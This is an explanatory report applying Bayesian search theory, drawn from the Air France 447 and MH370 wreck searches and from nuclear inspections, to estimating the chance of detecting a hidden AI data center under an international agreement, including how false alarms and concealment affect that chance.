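The three underwater searches, conducted over the course of a year, had a combined detection probability of 58% when the analysts allowed for the beacons either working or failing. FlightGlobal quoted this figure before the final search. Because the analysts distrusted the beacons, they drew a second map that assumed both had failed, which reduced the combined probability to 29%. Half of the original estimate therefore depended on the possibility that the two beacons had worked, although nobody had heard them. The second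 map also restored a high probability to the area around the last known position, which the ships had covered thoroughly.

A sonar team began searching there in late March 2011 and found the wreck on April 3, after one week. It lay about 5 miles north of the last known position, and the ships listening for the beacons had passed over the site in 2009. The BEA recovered one beacon and connected it to a fully charged battery, but it produced no signal. The crash had evidently damaged it, and the ships heard nothing from the other beacon, which suggests that it failed too.

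Stone and colleagues believe the investigators lost up to a year by not using Bayesian methods to plan the 2010 search, but they are judging their own method against a rival's. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), a commentary published with their paper, asks whether a Bayesian analysis of the same drift data would have led anywhere else. The beacons can't explain the whole delay either, because the drift calculation drew the sonar teams to the rectangle. But according to the commentary, the last search would have missed the wreck if its planners had ruled out the area the ships had already covered.

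Metron's method also had a flaw, which its analysts partly acknowledge. Whenever a ship's track passed within range of a point, they multiplied that point's weight by 0.23, the chance of hearing nothing. Two passes would leave 5% of the weight. But a dead beacon is silent on every pass, and their figures gave a 16% chance that both beacons were dead, so repeated passes should never have reduced the weight below 16% of its original value. The analysts write that they should have calculated the probabilities of beacon failure and location jointly, which would have avoided this error and made a second map unnecessary.

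### MH370, since 2014

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared on March 8, 2014, while flying from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 239 people aboard. Hourly signals between the aircraft and a satellite suggest that it flew for hours more and came down somewhere along an arc in the southern Indian Ocean. The Maritime Executive's *Ocean Infinity Launches New Search for Lost Flight MH370* (2025) puts the priority zone along this arc at about 120,000 square kilometers, roughly seven times the area of the circle for Air France 447.

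An Australian-led search for MH370 covered 120,000 square kilometers of seabed and cost $150 million, according to DW's *Four-year search ends for missing MH370*. A 2016 review moved the most likely area outside the searched zone, and the search ended in January 2017. In 2018, the marine robotics company Ocean Infinity searched for more than three months. Gartland (2026), in *Ocean Infinity's search for MH370 due to resume on December 6*, reports that the company covered more than 112,000 square kilometers, whereas The Maritime Executive reports 80,000.

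Ocean Infinity returned in March 2025 under an agreement that pays it $70 million if it finds the wreck of MH370 and nothing otherwise. It stopped after a few weeks, resumed at the end of the year and left the area on January 23, 2026. *Malaysia Airlines MH370 Search Yields No Results, Agency Says* (Lee, 2026) reports that the two phases covered 7,571 square kilometers of a planned 15,000 or so. Malaysia then extended the agreement until June 2027 so that the company could finish the search, which it planned to resume on December 6, 2026.

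After the search ended in January, Ocean Infinity's chief executive, Oliver Plunkett, said, "we can say with confidence that it isn't where we looked," according to Malay Mail's *Ocean Infinity ends latest MH370 hunt after 151 days at sea* (2026). The BEA could have said much the same about the waters where its ships had listened for the beacons. Plunkett may well be right, because sonar does not depend on a beacon, but a failed search still leaves some chance that the wreck is in the searched area. If that chance had been 20% before the search and the equipment had a 90% chance of finding the wreck there, it would be 2.4% afterward.

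It is also hard to tell from public figures how much the searches have achieved. Plunkett's company says it has mapped more than 140,000 square kilometers since 2018, but adding the latest search's 7,571 square kilometers to either published figure for 2018 doesn't give that total. Searchers have also covered some areas more than once, including most of one favored location twice, so analysts cannot update a probability map from the total area alone.

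Each failure has given more weight to places outside the searched zones. Gartland lists several that investigators still propose, including an undersea ridge farther northeast and a wider band on both sides of the arc. Richard Godfrey, an independent investigator, has moved his favored location from about 33 to about 29 degrees south as he has revised his calculations. Some people distrust the satellite data altogether and doubt that the aircraft reached the southern Indian Ocean.

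When a search fails, Bayes' rule requires analysts to raise the probability that the wreck is outside the search zone. Suppose they put 90% of the probability inside the zone and 10% outside it, and the search has a 90% chance of finding a wreck inside the zone. If it fails, the probability outside rises to 53%, and the assumptions behind the zone are then more likely to be wrong than right. But pieces of MH370 have washed up on distant shores, so the aircraft certainly crashed, and failed searches cannot lower the probability that a wreck exists.

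### Whether the sensor would have worked

The search for the Air France beacons is the clearest example of how a null result can mislead. The listening devices passed tests at the site, and the ships followed their planned tracks, but the searchers wrongly assumed that the beacons were making a sound. The beacons were dead, which tests of the listening devices could not reveal.

The later sonar searches produced images that showed objects as small as oil drums on the seabed, so the analysts had better evidence that the sonar would also show a field of wreckage. In a search for data centers, confirming that a satellite takes sharp pictures is the equivalent of testing the receiver. It is much harder to establish that a hidden facility would show the signs that analysts have learned to recognize at declared ones.

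The detection probability is therefore the chance that the method works on hidden facilities of this kind, multiplied by the chance that the search finds the facility if the method works. The same calculation gave 72% for beacons with a shared fate. In the running case, suppose the two chances are 80% and 90%. The detection probability is again 72%, and a null result lowers the probability of a hidden facility from 10% to 3.0%. Analysts who assumed that the method works would report 1.1%. If they later learned that it could not have worked, the probability would go back to 10%.

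The second number is harder to estimate. Even Metron, which had survival data for beacons in earlier crashes, had to choose some of its weights by judgment.

### An object that may not exist

Scorpion and the two airliners certainly existed, but a hidden data center may not, so the same failed search has different effects in the two cases. Suppose an object, if it exists, is in the north with probability 0.7 and in the south with probability 0.3. Searchers cover only the north, with an 80% chance of finding the object if it is there, and find nothing. The first column of the table is for a wreck known to exist, and the second is for the data center in the running case, which has a 10% prior probability of existing.

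| Hypothesis | Lost wreck | Possible hidden data center |
|---|---|---|
| In the north | 70% → 31.8% | 7% → 1.5% |
| In the south | 30% → 68.2% | 3% → 3.2% |
| Does not exist | 0% → 0% | 90% → 95.3% |

*Illustrative probabilities before and after a failed search of the north.*

These figures follow from Bayes' rule, with the probability of finding nothing at 44% for the wreck and 94.4% for the data center.

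For the wreck, all 38 percentage points that the north loses go to the south. For the data center, the north loses about 5.5 points, and 5.3 of them go to the hypothesis that no data center exists, so the probability that one exists anywhere falls from 10% to 4.7%.

In both columns, the south is now a little more than twice as likely as the north, so the best place to search next is the same. Analysts can therefore use the methods of wreck searches to decide where in a country to send inspectors. But they should not treat every failed search as a reason to believe that the data center is somewhere else, as wreck searchers do. If a government is certain that a hidden data center exists, as the first column assumes, no failed search will ever lower its probability below 100%.

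A failed search is also stronger evidence that the sensor doesn't work when the object is known to exist. Suppose the earlier method, which has a 20% chance of not working at all and otherwise finds the object 90% of the time, covers the whole territory. If a wreck is certainly there and the search finds nothing, the probability that the method doesn't work rises from 20% to 71%. In the running case, it rises only to 22%, because the absence of a data center would also explain the result. A treaty search could therefore fail without raising much suspicion that the method is useless, which makes trials at known facilities more important.

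## How likely is a hidden AI data center to be found?

The 80% detection probability in the running case is an assumption. Nobody appears to have published a measured probability for a hidden AI data center. The public evidence consists of expert judgments, one small test of an image classifier, and catalogs of data centers whose owners were mostly not trying to hide them.

### Estimates by size and method

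Koopmanschap and Barten assessed four sizes of facility, with and without an effort to hide them. They give grades rather than probabilities.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | No concealment | Active concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Mostly detectable | Hard to conceal, but cannot be ruled out |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite | Cannot be ruled out |
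| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinguishing feature from outside | No distinguishing feature from outside |

*Summarized from Koopmanschap and Barten.*

The chance of detection drops sharply below 10,000 H100-equivalents because cooling equipment stands out only at larger sites. A facility of that size fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

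Applying Bayes' rule requires a numerical probability that the search would find a hidden facility if one existed, and "mostly detectable" could mean 60% or 95%. In the running example, a failed search would lower the probability that a hidden facility exists from 10% to 4.3% if the chance of detection is 60%, and to 0.6% if it is 95%.

Satellites are the main search method partly because they don't need the state's permission. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, but they suggest that infrared images could reveal when one is running. The chips run and need cooling around the clock, so the data center's temperature may vary little between day and night. Aircraft and drones can take much sharper pictures, from the side as well as from above, but these still show only the outside of a building, and a state can close its airspace.

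A utility would notice a constant load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power day and night. Inspectors would need the utility's cooperation to see its records, and a facility with its own generators would not appear in them. Network traffic is less useful, because the distinctive exchanges between chips during training stay inside the facility. Ground sensors can pick up vibration and noise, even from underground sites, but only at close range, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider them useful for confirming a suspicion rather than for searching.

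Whistleblowers, building permits and sales records could all point to a hidden site that sensors miss, although a smaller site employs fewer people and leaves fewer traces. Baker and colleagues add that documents from suppliers of specialized data center components could show where the equipment went. They expect satellite images and public information to work best when inspectors can also visit suspicious sites.

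Koopmanschap and Barten argue that combining independent methods makes detection more likely, and they treat imagery and power monitoring as independent. Suppose imagery has a 60% chance of exposing a facility and power monitoring a 50% chance. If the two are independent, they have an 80% chance together, and finding nothing lowers the probability that a facility exists in the running case to 2.2%. But a state that disguises a building would probably try to hide its power use as well. In the worst case, power monitoring finds only facilities that imagery would also have found, so the combined chance of detection stays at 60% and the probability that a facility exists falls only to 4.3%.

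Koopmanschap and Barten say that the effect of active concealment is very uncertain, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research does not reflect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much computing power China could hide if it began diverting chips a year before a deal with the United States. A reader's comment on the group's post *Plan A* quotes the estimate, made with 80% confidence, that China could secretly acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 15 times as many as in the running case's facility, but the scenario is set in a future with far more chips. The estimate leaves out the chance of detection after the diversion, and the group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects.

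### The test behind the 10-megawatt limit

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025). Clymer tested whether a classifier could recognize data centers in satellite images. The classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

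The sample therefore contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the test cannot show where in that range the classifier begins to fail. Four sites are also too few to prove that it never finds small ones. If it recognized half of all small data centers, it would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

The perfect score above 10 megawatts is hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites it covers. Under a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three, if a method finds all n facilities in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

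The rule follows from the probability that a method with a miss rate of β finds n facilities in a row, which is (1 − β)^n. This probability is 5% when β is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the miss rate were higher, the method would find all n facilities less than 5% of the time.

| Facilities tested, all found | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence | Posterior probability at that miss rate |
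|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2.8% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.3% |

*Illustrative figures for the running case: prior probability 10%, no unresolved false alarms. The miss rates are exact; the rule of three gives 30%, 10% and 3%.*

These miss rates are upper limits, but Bayes' rule uses the average miss rate. If an analyst considered every miss rate equally likely before the test, the average after n finds and no misses is 1/(n + 2). With 30 facilities, that is 3.1%, and a null result would lower the probability in the running case to 0.3% rather than 1.0%. The score also doesn't measure false alarms, since a classifier that labeled every building a data center would never miss one.

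A facility below a fixed limit in megawatts can also hold more computing power as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 megawatts, or about 840 per megawatt. It projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, or about 2,300 per megawatt. At the later ratio, 10 megawatts would supply 23,000 H100-equivalents, and the facility in the running case would need about 44 megawatts instead of 100, which is still above Clymer's limit but by a much smaller margin.

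A facility's size also depends on which buildings count as part of it. Epoch AI treats nearby buildings with the same hardware owner or operator as one data center, usually if they are less than 10 kilometers apart. A 100-megawatt data center could therefore be one large building or ten 10-megawatt buildings. Suppose analysts have a 40% chance of recognizing each of the ten. If their mistakes are independent, they have a 99% chance of recognizing at least one. If the buildings look so similar that analysts would recognize either all of them or none, the chance is still 40%.

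### Known sites and hidden sites

Even a large test would measure how often a method finds hidden data centers only if those data centers resembled the test sites. Researchers can test a method only on sites they already know about, and these tend to be easier to find. Their owners have also usually had no reason to disguise them.

Suppose a method finds 95% of ordinary data centers but only 30% of disguised ones, and a hidden facility is equally likely to be either type. The detection probability is then 62.5%, and a failed search lowers the probability in the running case from 10% to 4.0%. Analysts who used only the 95% rate from ordinary sites would report 0.6%. If a hidden facility escaped the search, there is a 93% chance that it was disguised. Testing the method on another hundred ordinary sites would make the 95% estimate more precise, but not the 30% estimate.

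The research organization Epoch AI uses public information to catalog large AI data centers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it had located 15% of the world's frontier AI chips this way by mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find sites through news, satellite images and their own earlier work, then estimate each site's power and computing capacity from images, permits and company documents.

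Epoch AI concentrated on large facilities that it could verify from public sources, so the 85% of chips missing from its catalog include many that nobody tried to hide and Epoch AI did not try to find. The 15% it cataloged is therefore not a detection probability. Treating it as one would lower the probability in the running case only to 8.6%, but a well-funded search of a single country would probably have a better than 15% chance of detection. However, the catalog provides little evidence of how well Epoch AI could find data centers that a state hides.

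Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the more obscure sites will not appear in any news report, rumor or existing database, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI considers larger sites more likely to attract reports, but warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together have significant computing power. The facility in the running case is 100 megawatts.

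An older Epoch AI dataset covered some owners much better than others. Epoch AI's *Coverage* estimates that the dataset included 10% to 20% of the world's computing power in GPU clusters in early 2025. It covered 43% of Meta's computing power, 10% of Amazon's cloud division and none of Apple's. It also included 20% to 37% of Nvidia's H100 chips but only about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China, and its coverage of Chinese companies was especially poor. Such differences can arise without any concealment. A search based on public information works best where owners publish a lot, and a state breaking an agreement would publish as little as possible.

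### Construction, operation and maintenance

A facility may be easy to detect during construction and very hard to detect once it is running. James Teague and two colleagues found an extreme case of this when they examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed (*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*). They estimate that such a site would need 150 to 200 megawatts, allowing for servers, network equipment and possibly denser chips.

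Once the site is operating, satellite cameras and radar cannot detect it through 30 meters of water. In most open coastal waters, currents would spread its waste heat until the surface warmed by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 degrees Celsius. In calm water, the surface might warm by 0.7 to 2.4 degrees, which is easier to notice. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the transformers from perhaps 5 to 20 kilometers away, but the microphones would usually have to be inside the state's territorial waters, and ships, wind farms and offshore platforms make a similar sound.

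Construction is much more visible. The site would need a power cable from the shore and large pressure vessels, which only a limited number of shipyards can make. Around 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables a data center needs. Satellites can watch the shipyards and track the ships, but they would miss a cable laid before monitoring began.

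Ships would probably have to return to a seabed data center for maintenance. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, unexpected problems interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Many common repairs require someone to unplug a part or clean a cable. A state could instead install a lot of spare equipment, but that would be expensive and take a long time. For these reasons, Teague and colleagues consider the seabed a less likely hiding place than an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building. They think both would be easier to build unnoticed but might be easier to detect once finished.

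To estimate the chance of detecting a hidden data center, analysts need to know when their surveillance started as well as how good it is now. Suppose, for illustration, that surveillance has a 60% chance of exposing a facility during construction, a 10% chance from its normal operation and a 40% chance from maintenance, and that these chances are independent. The probability that the facility escapes detection is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 21.6%, so the detection probability is 78.4%. If the state finished construction before surveillance began, the detection probability is only 46%. In the running case, where the prior probability of a hidden facility is 10%, a failed search would lower it to 2.3% if surveillance covered all three phases, and to 5.7% if it missed construction.

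### Estimating by analogy

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same lack of data for longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and it began to pay more attention to undeclared facilities after failing to detect Iraq's secret program. Listner, Canty and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, note that many people thought the chance of detecting such facilities was impossible to quantify, because a secret facility could be anywhere in a country and it is unclear which signs would reveal it. But without numbers, an inspectorate cannot easily justify how it divides its budget between declared sites and the search for undeclared ones. Listner and colleagues therefore propose four ways to estimate the detection probability.

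The simplest method is to assume that inspectors are as likely to miss an undeclared nuclear site as the estimate for declared sites, which is 10% when they use every available measure. If they use only half of the measures, the detection probability falls from 90% to 45%. In the running case, a search that finds nothing would lower the probability of a hidden facility to 1.1% with all the measures and to 5.8% with half of them.

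Listner and colleagues concede that these numbers are nearly impossible to check. For data centers, estimating by analogy would be quick but mostly guesswork. An AI agreement would first need a record of inspections at declared data centers, and even a good record would be a poor guide to hidden ones. Inspectors at a declared site know where to look, while most of the difficulty with a hidden site is finding the right building. Halving the detection probability along with the effort also ignores diminishing returns. Under the random-search formula, if a search has a 90% chance of detection, one with half the effort still has a 68% chance.

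### Estimating from indicators

In the Bayesian approach, analysts list the signs a hidden data center might produce and estimate how often each sign appears when a data center exists and when none does. They combine the signs with Bayes' rule and raise an alarm if the probability of a data center exceeds a chosen threshold. By working through every combination of signs, they can calculate how often a real data center would fail to trigger the alarm.

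Suppose analysts look for three independent signs in the running case.

| Sign | Chance of seeing it if a facility exists | Chance of seeing it if none exists |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual cooling equipment | 60% | 2% |
| Unexplained constant power use | 50% | 5% |
| Reports from staff or suppliers | 40% | 4% |

*Illustrative figures.*

With a prior probability of 10% and an alarm threshold of 50%, either the cooling equipment alone or the other two signs together will trigger an alarm. The detection probability is then 68%, and the false-alarm probability is 2.2%. Raising the threshold to 90% lowers the detection probability to 42%, because an alarm then requires the cooling equipment and at least one other sign. The detection probability is also 42% if the threshold stays at 50% but the analysts start from a prior of 1%, because they then need stronger evidence to raise an alarm. A detection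 probability calculated this way therefore depends on the analysts' beliefs as well as on the quality of the search.

In the example with the 50% threshold, the absence of an alarm lowers the probability of a hidden facility from 10% to 3.5% on average. If analysts saw none of the three signs, the probability falls to 1.5%. If they saw only the unexplained power use, it rises to 22%, which is still too low to trigger an alarm. Inspectors should therefore report which signs they found, not only whether an alarm went off.

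The IAEA has a catalog of indicators for nuclear facilities, called the physical model, and an AI agreement would need its own. Data from declared data centers could be used to estimate how likely each sign is at an undisguised facility, and data from ordinary buildings could show how often the same signs appear when there is no facility. Estimating how likely each sign is at a disguised facility would still require judgment. Listner and colleagues point out a political difficulty: treating all states equally would mean giving them all the same prior probability, which is unrealistic.

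### Estimating from past cases

The frequentist approach estimates the miss probability from earlier cases by dividing the number of undetected violations by the total number of violations. Listner and colleagues like its simplicity but warn that there have been few nuclear violations to count. There have been no violations to count for hidden data centers under an international agreement.

Even a longer record would omit violations that are still secret. Suppose inspectors detected six hidden facilities and missed two others that were discovered years later. The estimated miss probability would be 2/8, or 25%. If two more facilities were still secret, the true figure would be 4/10, or 40%. Estimates of chip smuggling have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence that smugglers had brought nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, but its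 estimate of the true total ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

An inspectorate could measure its detection rate without waiting for violations. Before an agreement takes effect, analysts could search each country and submit a sealed list of the data centers they found. When the states then declared their sites, the inspectorate could calculate what share of the declared sites of each size were on the list. This test would probably cover hundreds of sites, but only those that states were willing to declare, so the inspectorate would also need trials in which one team disguises buildings and another tries to find them.

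### Estimating each stage of the search

The process approach divides the work of analysts into the five stages of the intelligence cycle, which are planning, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. A facility escapes if any stage fails. If the failures are independent, the detection probability is the product of the five success rates:

d = (1 − β₁) × (1 − β₂) × (1 − β₃) × (1 − β₄) × (1 − β₅)

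Here each β is the chance that one stage loses the evidence. Suppose the success rates in the running case are 95% for planning, 70% for collection, 95% for processing, 80% for analysis and 98% for dissemination. Although each rate is at least 70%, together they give a detection probability of only 50%, and a null result lowers the probability of a hidden facility to 5.3%. Raising collection to 90% would raise the detection probability to 64%, while making dissemination alone perfect would add only one percentage point to the original 50%.

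This is probably the most practical of the four approaches for data centers, because an inspectorate could test each stage without waiting for a real violation. It can check its own records for how much of a country its satellites photographed and how many flagged buildings an analyst reviewed. It can also mix images of known data centers into the analysts' normal work and count how many they recognize. The rates for collection and analysis are the hardest to measure, because they depend on how many signs a disguised facility would give off and whether analysts would understand them.

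## How do false alarms limit a search?

A detection probability means little without the false alarm rate, because a method can reach 100% detection by flagging every building. With any given method, analysts can usually raise the detection probability only by accepting more false alarms.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the alarm threshold

A test's sensitivity is the probability that it flags a building that holds a hidden data center, and its specificity is the probability that it does not flag a building that holds none. If analysts test every building in the country, the sensitivity is the detection probability d.

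Specificity is less directly linked to the false-alarm probability α, which applies to the whole search rather than to each building. With a specificity of 99.9%, each innocent building has a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm, but a search of 1,000 innocent buildings has a 63% chance of raising at least one.

Analysts usually score each building by how closely it resembles a data center, then flag the buildings that score above a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more data centers. Suppose the scores of ordinary buildings and data centers follow two bell curves of the same width, far enough apart that sensitivity is 90% when specificity is 99.9%. The table shows the effect of raising the threshold.

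| Specificity | Sensitivity | False alarms among a million buildings | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 1,000 | 1.1% |
| 99.99% | 74% | 100 | 2.8% |
| 99.999% | 54% | 10 | 4.8% |
| 99.9999% | 35% | 1 | 6.7% |

*Illustrative figures for the running case: prior probability 10%. The last column assumes that inspectors visit every flagged building and find nothing.*

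An inspectorate that can handle only ten false alarms would miss 46% of hidden facilities, so finding nothing would lower the probability in the running case to 4.8% instead of 1.1%. Analysts may be tempted to set the threshold too high because they hear about every false alarm but not about the facilities they miss.

Very high specificities are also hard to confirm. If a test on 3,000 ordinary buildings produces no false alarms, the rule of three implies only that the specificity is at least 99.9%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is at least 99.999% would take 300,000 buildings with no false alarms.

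### One facility among a million buildings

Suppose a state is hiding one facility among a million candidate buildings, and analysts check them all with a test that has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. They have a 90% chance of flagging the facility, but they also flag about 1,000 innocent buildings, or one in every thousand. Any one alarm therefore has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being right (0.9 in 1,000.9). Nearly all the alarms are false because there are so many innocent buildings and only one hidden facility.

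This calculation assumes that the facility exists. With the running example's prior probability of 10%, only about 1 alarm in 11,000 would be correct.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and its errors are independent of the first test's. About 10 false alarms remain, and if the facility exists, an alarm that passes both checks has about a 1 in 13 chance of being correct. But the facility must now trigger both checks, which lowers the total detection probability to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If inspectors then visit the remaining buildings and find nothing, the probability in the running case falls to 2.1%. Visiting all 1,000 buildings from the first test and finding nothing would have lowered it to 1.1%, so the second check avoids about 990 visits but leaves the probability one percentage point higher. Raising the threshold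 of the first test until 10 false alarms remain would be much worse, because it would cut the detection probability to 54%.

The results depend on the rule for combining the checks, not on their order. If analysts flag a building when either check is positive, the detection probability rises to 99%, and false alarms rise to about 11,000. Adding independent methods increases detection this way only if someone can handle the extra alarms.

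The second check also has to make different mistakes from the first. A cryptocurrency mine has heavy cooling and draws constant power, so an image check and a power check could both wrongly flag it. If the second check flags 10% of the 1,000 innocent buildings instead of 1%, 100 false alarms remain rather than 10.

Until inspectors visit the flagged buildings, the search may provide no evidence. The two checks would produce about 10 alarms in an innocent state and about 11 in a state with a hidden facility. If they produce exactly 10, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability of a hidden facility stays at 10% in the running case. It falls to 6.2% after inspectors have cleared five of the buildings and to 2.1% after they have cleared all ten. If the state refuses the visits, the search loses nearly all its value.

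### How many buildings look like a data center?

The number of look-alikes depends on the size of the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, with 70% confidence. Pilz and Heim think this range is probably too low because it leaves out many company-owned and Chinese data centers. Other buildings with a constant load are also look-alikes.

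| Constant load | Data centers worldwide | Other users with a similar load |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges |
| 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States alone |

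*Summarized from Koopmanschap and Barten. The data center counts are for facilities above each load.*

Cryptocurrency mines are probably the most troublesome source of false alarms in a search for a large facility. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 in the United States, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. Their average capacity is 75 megawatts, not far below the 100 megawatts of the facility in the running case, and some reach 500 megawatts.

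A list of a million candidates is realistic only for small facilities. For a 100-megawatt site, analysts could rule out declared data centers and every building without a very large power supply. But the remaining buildings are the hardest to tell apart, so specificity falls. If 500 sites remain and specificity is 95%, the search still produces about 25 false alarms. An agreement could reduce this number by requiring states to also declare cryptocurrency mines and other facilities that constantly draw a lot of power.

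### Dividing effort between finding and checking

False alarms take up time that inspectors could spend searching. In search theory, a contact is a signal that may come from the object being sought. A broad search produces contacts, and an investigation identifies each one. According to *An Optimal Investivation in Two Stage Search with Recognition Errors* (Komiya, Iida and Hohzaki, 2006), Stone and Stanshine worked out how to plan the broad search when searchers investigate every contact without interruption until they have identified it.

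False contacts make planning harder. Under Koopman's rule, planners can fix the whole schedule in advance. But Dobbie's *Some Search Problems with False Contacts* (1973) shows that when the false contacts are real objects, the best plan generally depends on how many the searchers have already found.

Investigating every contact to the end can also be a mistake. If a contact came from noise in the sensor, there is no object to find, and the searchers could keep looking indefinitely. Iida, Hohzaki and Kaiho (1997), in *Optimal Investigating Search Maximizing the Detection Probability*, calculated when to give up. In one of their examples, half the contacts are real, a new contact arrives every five days on average, and confirming a real one takes an average of one day (a "day" here stands for the paper's abstract unit of time). If less than about 3.85 days of the search remain, the searchers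 should spend all of it on the contact they have. If much more time remains, the formula implies that they should abandon the contact after about two and a half days.

Komiya and colleagues modeled a search with false objects and errors of judgment. In their main example, the searchers expect eight contacts during the operation, misjudge 40% of the real and false objects they identify, and lose a lot of time whenever they mistake a false object for the target. The contacts fall into four classes, whose chances of being real range from 10% to 40%. The best plan ignores the weakest class until near the end of the search, when a better contact is unlikely to appear, and gives the stronger classes more time. Searchers should also give up on a contact sooner when contacts are frequent. With no noise, they should usually keep investigating until they know what they have found.

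These models come from searches for moving targets underwater, where a contact can escape if nobody follows it up at once. A building doesn't move, so inspectors can collect alarms, rank them and visit the most suspicious first. Suppose an inspectorate has 525 working days to look for a facility among 20,000 large buildings. Analysts can screen 400 buildings a day with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and each visit to settle an alarm takes five days. Screening the whole list takes 50 days and produces about 200 false alarms, but the remaining 475 days allow only 95 visits.

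| Plan | Detection probability | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Screen every building, visit 95 flagged buildings at random | 43% | 6.0% |
| Screen half the buildings, visit every flagged one | 45% | 5.8% |
| Screen every building, visit the 95 with the highest scores | 84% | 1.7% |

*Illustrative figures for the running case: prior probability 10%. The last row assumes bell-curve scores, as before.*

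If analysts only sort buildings into flagged and unflagged, they gain nothing by screening more than inspectors can check. Ranking the flagged buildings instead nearly doubles the probability of detection for the same effort.

*Optimal Search Density for a Stationary Target Among Stationary False Targets* treats a case in which searchers must decide immediately whether a contact is the target and, if they say yes, end the search. An inspectorate is in a similar position if it can accuse a state only once.

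### Kumchang-ri, 1998 to 1999

Checking a single alarm can take far more than five days of work. In the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea agreed to freeze its nuclear program in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. In 1996 US intelligence agencies reportedly noticed an underground site at Kumchang-ri (also spelled Kumchang-ni), about 25 miles from the nuclear center at Yongbyon. In a classified report from late 1997, quoted in *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program* (Niksch 2001), the Defense Intelligence Agency said that it had not determined the site's function, but that the site "could be intended as a nuclear production and/or storage site."

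Much of this caution was lost when the story became public in August 1998. Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 17 August, 1998* (1998) cited a New York Times report that intelligence agencies believed the site was the centerpiece of an effort to revive the weapons program. The Los Angeles Times' *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say* reported that analysts expected a reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium within two to six years. A week later, Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 August, 1998* (1998) cited a trade journal's report that officials had no hard information linking the tunnels to any nuclear facility.

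NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* describes suggestive evidence: the military crew that had built Yongbyon was also working at Kumchang-ri, the excavation seemed large enough for a reactor, and the dams and pipeline could have supplied its cooling water. But most of these signs would also fit other underground projects, and North Korea had many. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Quinones noted from his own visits that the country used underground sites for various purposes, and he urged the United States to inspect this one before drawing conclusions.

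The United States and North Korea held four rounds of talks before agreeing in March 1999 to let inspectors in. North Korea first asked for $300 million, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*. During the talks, some members of Congress threatened to stop paying for the fuel oil, which could have ended the freeze on the plutonium program the United States already knew about.

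A team of 14 Americans spent three days at the site in May, nine months after the first press reports. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reports that they measured and filmed all the underground areas of the main complex. They found that the tunnels were almost all bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. According to FAS's *Kumchangni*, the site contained no reactor or plutonium plant, finished or unfinished, and its layout suited neither, although North Korea could have adapted it with substantial changes. A second visit in May 2000 found the site unchanged, according to the U.S. Department of State's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

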